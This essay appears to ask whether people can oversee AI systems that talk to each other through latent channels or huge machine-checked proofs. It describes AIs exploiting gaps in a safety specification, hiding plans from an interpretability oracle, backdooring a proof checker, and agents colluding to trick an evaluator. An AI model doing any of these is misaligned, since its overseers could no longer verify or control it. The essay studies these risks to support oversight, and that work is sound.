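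The test with private facts suggests another method, because the receiver in that test was a copy of the sender's model and could answer a question about the message in ordinary language. The data centre's operators could copy a message that A had sent to B, give it to their own copy of the model, and ask what A had proposed. They would have to know what to ask and rely on the copy to answer honestly. The method would also fail if the AIs had agreed on meanings that an ordinary copy had never learned. But the operators would learn far more than they could from the raw numbers, and they could check the method's reliability by testing it on messages whose contents they already knew.

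Rival AIs may also have their own reasons to keep using text, which lets them choose what to mention. The cache that LatentMAS passes on covers everything the sender has read and thought. If B's instructions include the lowest share of the processors it would accept, sending the cache would give A that figure. This kind of latent communication suits copies that work for the same owner much better than parties to a deal.

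*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the field, supports this view. Latent methods need access to the inside of both models. The survey recommends them for closely linked agents when language is the main source of overhead and people can interpret the channel well enough to find faults. People have also built these channels deliberately. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, researchers trained a channel between models that refine a whole passage over several steps. They did this to test whether the channel carried useful content, not whether the models would have invented one unprompted.

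### What developers control

AI companies have a lot of influence over whether AIs keep using words. Du and colleagues note that their method doesn't work with models that customers can reach only through a company's interface, because the interface doesn't expose hidden states. So two such models from different companies have to communicate in text, or in something else their interfaces accept. This barrier doesn't exist inside a single company, and a company that runs thousands of copies of one model would gain the most from a channel four times as fast.

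Some researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere have argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. The title of their July 2025 paper, which Roytburg and colleagues cite, calls the ability to monitor that reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity". Outsiders benefit only indirectly from readable reasoning when a company shows them summaries of it.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure to make a model's reasoning readable could encourage the model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the private reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable argument, which is close to what Kim and Lee later did. The operators would then have both B's rough reasoning, which shows more of how B reached its decision, and a polished version that is easier to check.

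Ordinary training may not protect readability either. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models, programs that score a model's output during training. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no relation to how much the reasoning helped a weaker reader. Developers who want that quality would have to measure it separately.

### Training AIs to convince a peer

The experiments on text and on latent channels suggest that people can read what AIs send each other mainly when something makes the AIs write for a weaker reader. A small verifier had that effect in the OpenAI study, and a company interface that accepts only text has part of it. Two strong AIs that share a fast private channel and answer only to each other have no comparable reason to write for people. This supports the view that AIs would rely on formats only machines can check, but the evidence is indirect, because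 nobody has properly tested what happens to AIs' writing when their reward depends on convincing a strong peer.

The equal-sized verifier came closest to testing this, and a better test could build on it. Researchers would give each AI private facts about its own plans and reward it when a peer of similar ability correctly predicted which promises it would keep. Some AIs would have an incentive to mislead, as the sneaky prover did. A second group would face a much weaker verifier, and researchers would compare the groups at equal accuracy. Both groups could use text, latent messages or a mixture.

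People would then have hours, instead of 45 seconds, to read whatever the AIs had sent, and the best available tools for decoding latent messages. They would predict which promises the AIs would keep and what each AI would do in a shortage that its messages had not mentioned. If they predicted as accurately from messages written for peers as from messages written for weak verifiers, that would strongly support the optimistic view.

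## Is it enough for people to check what they cannot understand?

If AIs write mainly for other AIs, people may often have to settle for running a checker on something they cannot follow. Mathematicians faced this situation on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. Within a day, other mathematicians had confirmed that it was correct, but they could not say why the hypothesis was true.

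### A proof without an explanation

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, implies a strict limit on the errors of a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. Up to a million, the formula estimates 78,628 primes, and the true count is 78,498.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. The volunteers had worked through four questions that, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release:

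1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The statement was already in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
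4. Could the proof be exploiting a bug in the checker? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Only the first question requires a person to read mathematics for its meaning, and the statement is short. Nobody could have read the proof's 17 million lines in that time. At five seconds a line, forty hours a week, looking at every line once would take more than 11 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof contains more Lean than people have ever written.

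The fourth question matters because checkers do have bugs. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) mentions one in the proof assistant Coq that briefly let false theorems through in the early 2010s. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) cites a post-mortem that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published in August on a similar soundness bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past every checker, including the two with proofs of their own reliability.

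People who distrusted the announcement could also repeat the check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files on his university's servers and running a second, independently written checker on the 1.5 million definitions and results that the proof depends on. The second checker found no errors.

### The proof that people wrote

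A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. According to *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, and his former teacher, Brian Conrad, had studied the draft for months. They had planned to spend another year polishing it and showing it to experts, but abandoned the plan when the AI proof appeared.

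The draft does not prove the Riemann hypothesis as it stands. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of those could be easily repaired slips. The more serious finding was that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo would have to prove that step separately, which would be as hard as the original problem.

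Masullo wrote his argument for people, but people still needed machines to establish quickly where it failed. This is a point in favour of checking, because an overseer who could follow every sentence of B's explanation might still miss a gap that a proof checker would catch at once.

### How much of the length was necessary

When Alpöge released the proof, he said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspected that most of them were unnecessary.

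He seems to have been right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two much shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. The shorter of the two also passed Rubinstein's checks. He had meanwhile directed three AI systems to write a guide to the argument, and McBurnett lists another written account, by Jimmie Adriazola, a mathematician at Arizona State University.

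| Version | Length | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17 million lines | A complete proof, with no explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | An account in classical terms that depends on 13 hypotheses it does not prove |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 lines | A complete proof |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 lines | A complete proof, with a reading guide |
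| Adriazola's account, by 30 November | 73 pages | A readable account that lists the steps it takes on trust |

The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original. At five seconds a line, someone could look through it in under three weeks. Yu and Jia had thought it plausible that AI systems were producing proofs nobody could shorten much. The original proof was long mainly because nobody had tried to shorten it, and the same could be true of proofs that A and B exchange. If so, people who want readable proofs should ask for them before concluding that they are impossible.

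But the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. Shortening a proof removes repetition, but it can also remove the intermediate steps and signposts that help a person follow it. Gross and colleagues found that understanding a neural network helps people write shorter proofs about it, but the shortest proof may still convey that understanding poorly.

A result can even be short enough to check by hand and still be mysterious. In July 2026, mathematicians learned of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a simple test for being reversible, then other polynomial formulas can always reverse it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that a brief calculation verifies the counterexample, but that the mathematician Terence Tao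 thought it looked like a "massive miracle". He then wrote an explanation of it. Checking the formulas gave people little idea of how to find another counterexample.

AI-written proofs also tend to have a style that slows human readers down. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that they often rebuild an argument from basic principles where a mathematician would cite a known result. It suggests that readers could learn to expect this. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that automatically translating each line of a formal proof into English is fairly easy, but that the English will be just as hard to learn from. An explanation has to pick out the key ideas and suit a particular audience, which, according to the paper, will probably be much harder to automate than formal proof.

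Yet AI systems can write proofs whose exposition experts accept. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, mathematicians graded answers on both correctness and exposition. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that at least one of four AI systems produced a passing answer to seven of the ten problems. When AI proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the autumn, human experts managed to work through the argument (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

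### Does a proof have to give people understanding?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible, and that mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas with each other. Their reason is that a proof, unlike an expert's testimony that a theorem is true, lets people check the reasoning for themselves, at least in principle. They acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but mathematicians have developed ways of finding these together because they can discuss the ideas.

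On De Toffoli and Duede's view, 17 million lines of Lean fall short however many checkers accept them. But this case relies less on testimony than it seems. Rubinstein ran the checks himself, so he did not have to take Alpöge's word for anything. He did have to trust the checkers, but these are far smaller than the proof, several people wrote them independently, and anyone can test them on other proofs. Trusting them is more like trusting a set of scales than trusting an expert. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about insight. A mathematician who runs a checker on the Riemann proof learns nothing about prime numbers except that the hypothesis is true.

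Conrad objected to the release itself, telling *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Persiflage thinks Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. But he also tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he treats the release as the start of the work on the hypothesis.

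The strongest reason to value certainty without understanding is that mathematicians can use it immediately. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". All of those results became unconditional on 21 November. Going from "if P, then Q" to Q requires only that P is true, so nobody had to understand the proof to benefit from it in this way.

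Extending a proof's methods usually requires understanding them. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the proof within ten days to related hypotheses about whole families of number systems, although the extension still depends on three published theorems. In the past, such an extension would have shown that someone understood the original proof. Because AI did much of the work in this case, the extension is weaker evidence that any person understood it.

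A commenter on Persiflage's post argued that mathematicians already accept proofs that nobody understands. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Yu and Jia, the printed proof takes up about ten thousand journal pages. But human proofs of that size usually have a hierarchy of intermediate results and key ideas that mathematicians can summarise, so a community can understand a proof even if no single member understands all of it. A regulator or company overseeing an AI system could divide it among many specialists in the same way. Their combined understanding would be useful as long as they could also explain to each other how the parts fit together.

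### Tao's case for digesting proofs

Three months before Alpöge's release, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He describes five stages in solving a problem: someone produces a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up clearly, other mathematicians absorb the result into their own work, and it enters the textbooks in its most natural form, which is often quite different from the original. AI speeds up the first two stages most. Tao therefore expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can explain or absorb them, and he wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting a proof and less for being first to find one.

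He also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if it has been formally verified. If this rule had applied to releases like Alpöge's, it would have held back the people who shortened and explained his proof, because they could start only once he had made it public. Releasing the proof but calling it incomplete would avoid that problem.

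Some evidence suggests that unexplained results hold back later work. Chuma and colleagues describe a pattern that Tao has noticed, in which the people who prompted an AI to find a result cannot answer questions about it. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers join the field. They also quote Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, as writing that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". These are observations by people close to the field, and nobody has yet measured how common the pattern is.

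Tao warns that a highly polished AI text can make the hardest step look as routine as the rest. In a human proof, the parts that the author found difficult tend to show, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers can see where to slow down. The warning applies directly to explanations that AIs write for overseers. If B wrote a smooth ten-page account of why it will keep to its share of the processors, the one doubtful assumption might read just like the safe ones.

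### The case for checking AI systems

Mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but the operators of a data centre might be content to know that B will stay within its 40 per cent. For the operators, a proof they can check but not follow could be enough.

The most developed version of this idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro. It combines three components:

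- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. In the data centre, it would cover the processors, the jobs and how the scheduler assigns one to the other.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as B using at most 40 per cent of processor time.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. Where certainty is out of reach, the proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

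People would trust a small checker and read the specification, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier proposal, but they would also have to read the world model. The paper ranks ways of building a world model, from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect up to and beyond models that human experts have fully audited.

The Riemann proof makes one part of this plan more credible by showing that people can come to rely on an enormous proof from an AI within a day, without trusting the AI. Software offers evidence closer to the operators' problem. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, as Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first. Such work used to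 be so slow that experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

One proof about a library for RISC-V chips establishes that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. A programmer can understand that guarantee without seeing the proof, and can also see that it does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or programs that run without crashing but give the wrong answer. Within its limits, the guarantee is far stronger than testing because it covers every input, not just the ones somebody tried.

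These proofs are about ordinary code rather than a model's weights, so for now the approach suits the software around an AI better than the AI itself.

### What a true proof can leave out

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it moves the risk into the specification and the world model, where a proof checker cannot help. Suppose the data centre has 1,000 identical processors, and B proves that in every hour its jobs will use at most 40 per cent of processor time. B could stay within that limit by running on 400 processors for the whole hour, as everyone expects, or by taking all 1,000 for 24 minutes, which is 40 per cent of an hour. If B took all 1,000 and A had a job due within the next ten minutes, A would miss its deadline even though what B proved was still true.

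Suppose B does run on 400 processors, and the operators replace 400 of the 1,000 with new ones that work twice as fast. B moves its jobs to the new ones. If an old processor does one unit of work an hour, the data centre can now do 600 + 800 = 1,400 units an hour. B gets 800 of them, or 57 per cent, and A gets the other 43 per cent. The agreed split has almost reversed, although B still uses exactly 40 per cent of processor time.

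The 24-minute trick works because the specification sets a limit for each hour but not for each minute. The trick with the faster processors works because all processors are the same in the world model. The operators could fix both problems by limiting B's share of the work done in every minute. They could do this without reading the proof, but somebody would have to think of the problems first.

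The comparison with mathematics fails here because an operator who wants a proof that B will not harm anyone has no agreed statement of what that means. Mathematicians had studied the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before the proof appeared, and they agreed about what it meant, so the version in Lean only had to match a statement they already understood. Dickson's doubts about modelling the world also apply, because the processors in a data centre are much easier to describe than the people who depend on it.

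Supporters can reply that partial guarantees accumulate. Once the operators have limited B's share in every minute, B cannot use the 24-minute trick again, and later specifications can include the same limit. This reply is persuasive for well-known kinds of failure, such as the memory errors in the 123 libraries. It is less persuasive if B is much better than people at finding gaps in a specification, because the operators would learn about each gap only after B had used it.

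The four questions about the Riemann proof suggest some precautions. The people who rely on a proof should settle the specification before anyone writes the proof, and keep it in a separate file that the prover cannot change. They should also use several independent checkers. But A and the operators also have to ask whether the program in the proof is the one that is running, which mathematicians did not have to ask.

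Understanding B would help the operators most before they wrote the specification. If they could see that B ranks processors by speed when it plans its work, they would probably think to ask what happens when some processors are faster than others. Reading the proof might not prompt that question, since it might never mention speed.

### Can people learn what a machine knows?

The best-known evidence that people can learn from the internal workings of a stronger machine comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept only the ideas that passed two tests. Each idea had to be more characteristic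 of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and it had to be teachable to another AI, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it. To test this, the researchers showed the weaker version example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in new ones.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the ideas that remained. They first solved a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the last set than on the first. With only four players and no comparison group, practice may explain some of the improvement. But besides checking that AlphaZero's moves were good, the players applied what they had seen to positions they had not studied, which is part of understanding an idea.

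The chess study used a weaker AI to find ideas that people could learn, much as Kirchner and colleagues used a small verifier to make a large model's solutions easier for people to judge. Because the grandmasters saw only ideas that the weaker program could learn, the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The four players were also among the best in the world at a game that people have studied for centuries, and no one has comparable expertise in predicting what a language model will do.

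Another approach is to have one AI describe the inside of another in words. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of what each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL responds to. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. A high score means the explanation helped its reader predict new cases, but that reader was an AI. Just over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, so the method failed to explain most of the network well.

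More recent tools can answer questions about a model in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the researchers used an oracle to recover a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at the word without saying it. The oracles could also find information that a model had learned in earlier training and that did not appear in the text it was reading. They matched or beat earlier methods of looking inside a model on all four main tests.

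With such a tool, the operators could ask whether B is planning to use the faster processors without first writing a specification. But they would get an answer from another opaque network instead of a proof. A fluent answer might describe B's internal state or just be a plausible guess, in the same way that Kim and Lee's translations do not necessarily describe how the solver reached its answer.

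As with latent messages, the operators could test the oracle on known contents, here secrets they had trained into copies of B. A high score would justify relying on the oracle for similar secrets. It would be weaker evidence that the oracle was reliable about plans B had formed itself, especially if B knew the operators were using an oracle and had a reason to hide those plans from it.

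## What would keep people able to read AI systems in the long run

People can use a proof checker or investigate a model's internal states only while someone funds the work and has access to the evidence. Whether the funding and access last depends partly on markets, laws and habits. Even now, people can establish little about the goals of the systems they run.

### What outside reviewers could establish in 2026

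Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (goals that conflict with what the developers intended) without the company knowing. It also lists reasons this could be wrong. For example, the models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out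 misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In the data centre, this would be like concluding that B won't take over the processors because it can't, with little evidence about whether it would if it could, which becomes less reassuring as B grows more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing from it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Anthropic has begun to give METR such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the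 company's own.

Even if that gap closed, outsiders would know only as much as the company does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to do well on those tests. Better access does not always bring clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to take part of the conclusion on trust.

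### How trust passes from old tools to new ones

People wrote the core of today's proof checkers, and they still write or approve the specifications that matter most. Over a few decades, AIs may take over writing both. Each time a new tool replaces an old one, people can either use the old tool to verify the new one or accept the new one because it seems to work.

Suppose the operators of the data centre begin with a 300-line checker that they have read from start to finish. Years later, an AI offers them one with two million lines that runs a thousand times faster. Instead of reading it, they can ask for a proof that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept, and check that proof with the old checker. If it passes, their confidence in the old checker extends to the new one, and they can test the next replacement the same way.

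People cannot ask for a proof that the new checker is always right. By Löb's theorem, no consistent logical system of this kind can prove that even about its own rules. The problem is worse if the AIs switch to a stronger logic that can prove some statement P that the old one can't. Suppose the old system could prove that the stronger one is always right. It could also confirm by calculation that the stronger system has a proof of P. Together, these would give a proof of P in the old system, which contradicts the assumption that it can't prove P. People would have to accept the stronger logic on other grounds, much as mathematicians accept standard set theory because a century of use has turned up no contradiction.

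Specifications are harder to hand over than checkers. If an AI writes a longer specification that also covers the network and the power supply, it can prove that any program meeting the new specification also meets the old one. The original promise still holds, although someone has to judge whether the additions are sensible. But suppose the data centre installs hardware on which every job runs on every chip at once. "At most 40 per cent of processor time" no longer has a clear meaning, and the operators need a new measure of B's share. A checker can't verify whether the new measure captures what they originally wanted, because they never wrote that down in a form the checker could use.

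Small losses of meaning add up when a specification is rewritten many times. If each rewriting independently had a 98 per cent chance of preserving what people intended, the original intention would survive 20 rewritings only about two times in three. People may never notice this drift if they only compare each version with the one before, but they can correct it if they understand the latest specification and compare it with the original purpose.

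The software underneath a proof checker can also compromise it. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a doctored compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). It would insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. It would also insert both tricks whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so the source code of later versions would show no sign of them. An AI could attack a proof checker the same way. One defence is to build the suspect compiler from its source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the original. This works if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. Independent tools, like those volunteers used on the Riemann proof, will be harder to find if copies of one AI have written all the available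 tools, so people have a reason to keep some old compilers and machines.

People may stop testing the links because every earlier test passed. AIs already do part of the work. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. An AI reviewer may well find mistakes that people miss, but relying on it becomes dangerous when nobody can tell whether its reviews are good.

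### Why AIs might stop writing for people

If A and B made 10,000 small agreements a day and each took a member of staff five minutes to read, the operators would need about 104 full-time readers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI systems more control, possibly until they can no longer compete.

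Sampling greatly reduces how much people have to read. One person could read 100 of each day's 10,000 agreements, chosen at random. If ten a day were harmful, that person would have only a 10 per cent chance of picking one on a given day, but a 95 per cent chance within 30 days. Sampling is therefore good protection against a harmful practice that A and B repeat, provided the reader recognises it, but the reader would have only a 1 per cent chance of picking a single disastrous agreement.

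The larger worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people will lose their importance to the institutions that now serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states treat people fairly well partly because they need people's work, spending, taxes and military service. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Voting and consumer choice also give people influence, but the paper argues that institutions' dependence on people may matter more, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen it disappear. People would lose their importance as companies and governments replaced them with AI one task at a time, even if no AI plotted against them.

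The same argument applies to readable documents. An employer writes a contract that its staff can follow because it needs them to sign it and do the work. If AIs did the work and other AIs approved the terms, a company would have less reason to pay for a version that people could read, and people would have less reason to learn to read such documents. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall as soon as a job looks likely to be automated, before AI can fully do it. If this happened with auditing, too few people would be able to check AI systems while checking was still most useful.

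AIs may also change which ideas spread, by favouring those that are easy for AIs to understand and pass on. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, which entered later training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The case only partly supports the prediction, because the harm was small and people did much of the spreading themselves because they found Sydney entertaining.

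*Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI progress continuing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share this assumption. It may be wrong, because people who lost their incomes might vote for restrictions or refuse to cooperate while the economy still needed them, which could slow the process or change its direction.

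Carter, a computational biologist, extends the concern to science in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). He fears that AIs will express their discoveries in concepts that people lack and write them up for other AIs. He uses chess as a model. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, but by the time of AlphaZero a human partner added nothing. Today's grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with engines, although they can't fully explain many of the engines' moves. Carter also mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, where some agents gave up English, but he concedes that most of what they wrote was closer to junk than to science.

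But Carter also gives a reason to expect some readability to last. A discovery is useful only once someone turns it into a medicine, a material or a policy, and that work passes through laboratories, clinics and regulators. He concludes that people cannot use discoveries that nobody can interpret. His own example of metformin suggests that people need less understanding than this. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials showed that it was effective. Regulators may therefore keep demanding test results they can read, even when they cannot read the theories behind them.

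He proposes a "translation layer", software that turns AI findings into something human scientists can evaluate. He also proposes new archives for the findings and tools for tracking how communities of AI scientists develop their ideas. The translations would need independent testing and readers who have some power over what happens next. Carter relies on human laboratories and regulators to keep science readable, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to replace people in those institutions, among others.

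### Who has to read a deal before honouring it

A and B can write a private agreement in any form they like if they control everything it promises. They have less freedom if they need a bank to pay, an owner to hand over equipment or a court to award damages. A judge can't order B to perform an obligation that nobody can explain to the court. Customers and insurers can refuse deals they don't understand, and regulators can ban such deals. People are best able to insist on agreements they can read when they own the assets, and least able when a program already controls them, as with the delegates that divide up processors.

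Payments are a useful test because companies are now writing rules for purchases by AI agents. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is meant to establish whether a user authorised a purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. It uses a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the user has approved. According to PayPal, if the user is present, the merchant signs the contents of the shopping cart and the user signs to approve them. This lets the user read the final deal before it goes through.

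Users read less when they are absent while an agent buys something for them. According to Eco, a company that has published a guide to the protocol, the user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits in advance. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs the final mandate with its own key, and the other parties check it against the limits. If a user allowed up to 100 euros for a pair of shoes, the agent could pay 99 euros when another shop was selling them for 70. The payment would be valid, and the user might never learn why the agent chose the more expensive shop.

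AP2's specification also requires all validation to happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. A language model can do the shopping, but it can't judge for itself whether the purchase is within the limits. People can easily audit this check, though the model's choice of what to buy can stay opaque.

Card companies are working on similar rules. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework. It would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are developing common standards for identifying agents, The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports.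 These efforts concern who the agent is and what its user permitted, so an agent can meet both requirements without explaining its reasoning.

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to explain their own conduct. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The public can read the frameworks, and investigators can use them to hold a company to its commitments. But the law does not require a model's reasoning, or an agreement between two models, to be understandable to anyone.

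### One document for two readers

Regulators who wanted to require readable agreements could use the Ricardian contract, which the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg devised in the 1990s for trading financial assets online. It is a single signed document that people can read as an ordinary contract and software can read as data. Every later transaction refers to the contract by a fingerprint of its whole text.

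In the data centre, the contract might contain the sentence "B may use at most 40 per cent of capacity in any minute, except in an emergency." The program that assigns processors would take the limit directly from that sentence, so it would always use the same number that the operators read. If B later claimed the limit had been 50 per cent, anyone could check B's version of the contract against the fingerprint.

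"Emergency" is harder. The program needs an exact test, such as demand above 90 per cent of capacity, while an operator reading the contract may think of a fire or a power cut. If demand passes 90 per cent for three hours every afternoon, B can exceed its limit for 21 hours a week without breaking the program's rule. Keeping both versions in one document makes the mismatch easier to find but does not remove it.

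The parties therefore have to decide in advance whether the human reading or the program's reading is binding. If the human reading is binding, a court may have to undo transactions the software has already carried out, and A and B will trust the arrangement less. If the program's reading is binding, people are held to terms they may have misunderstood. The format also cannot show that the document is the whole agreement, because A and B could sign a readable contract for the operators and keep a private one between themselves.

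The main drawbacks of this design are that it would be slower and less flexible. AIs would have to express their deals in terms that people use, and might have to give up some deals they couldn't express that way. For occasional large agreements, such as a year's supply of computing power, these drawbacks may be small compared with the value at stake. For thousands of tiny trades, the parties could sign one readable set of rules that each trade refers to, though people would then be reading the rules rather than the trades themselves.

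### Open to people, closed to each other

Developers could try to make AIs easier for people to inspect than for other AIs, the reverse of what most discussion of deals between AIs assumes. The operators would have full access to both AIs' weights, logs and reasoning, while the AIs could exchange only plain text through a channel the operators record. Neither AI could inspect the other or send it a private proof.

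This would apply Duclaux and colleagues' suggestion to control what AIs can learn about each other, to make collusion less likely. But two copies of one model have a lot of information about each other even without inspection, so the operators would have to use different models and hide which was which. The paper also mentions reports on incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to gain information for the others, which looks individually irrational. If AIs cooperate even when they seem to have no individual reason to, limiting what they can learn about each other may prevent less collusion than the paper's theory predicts.

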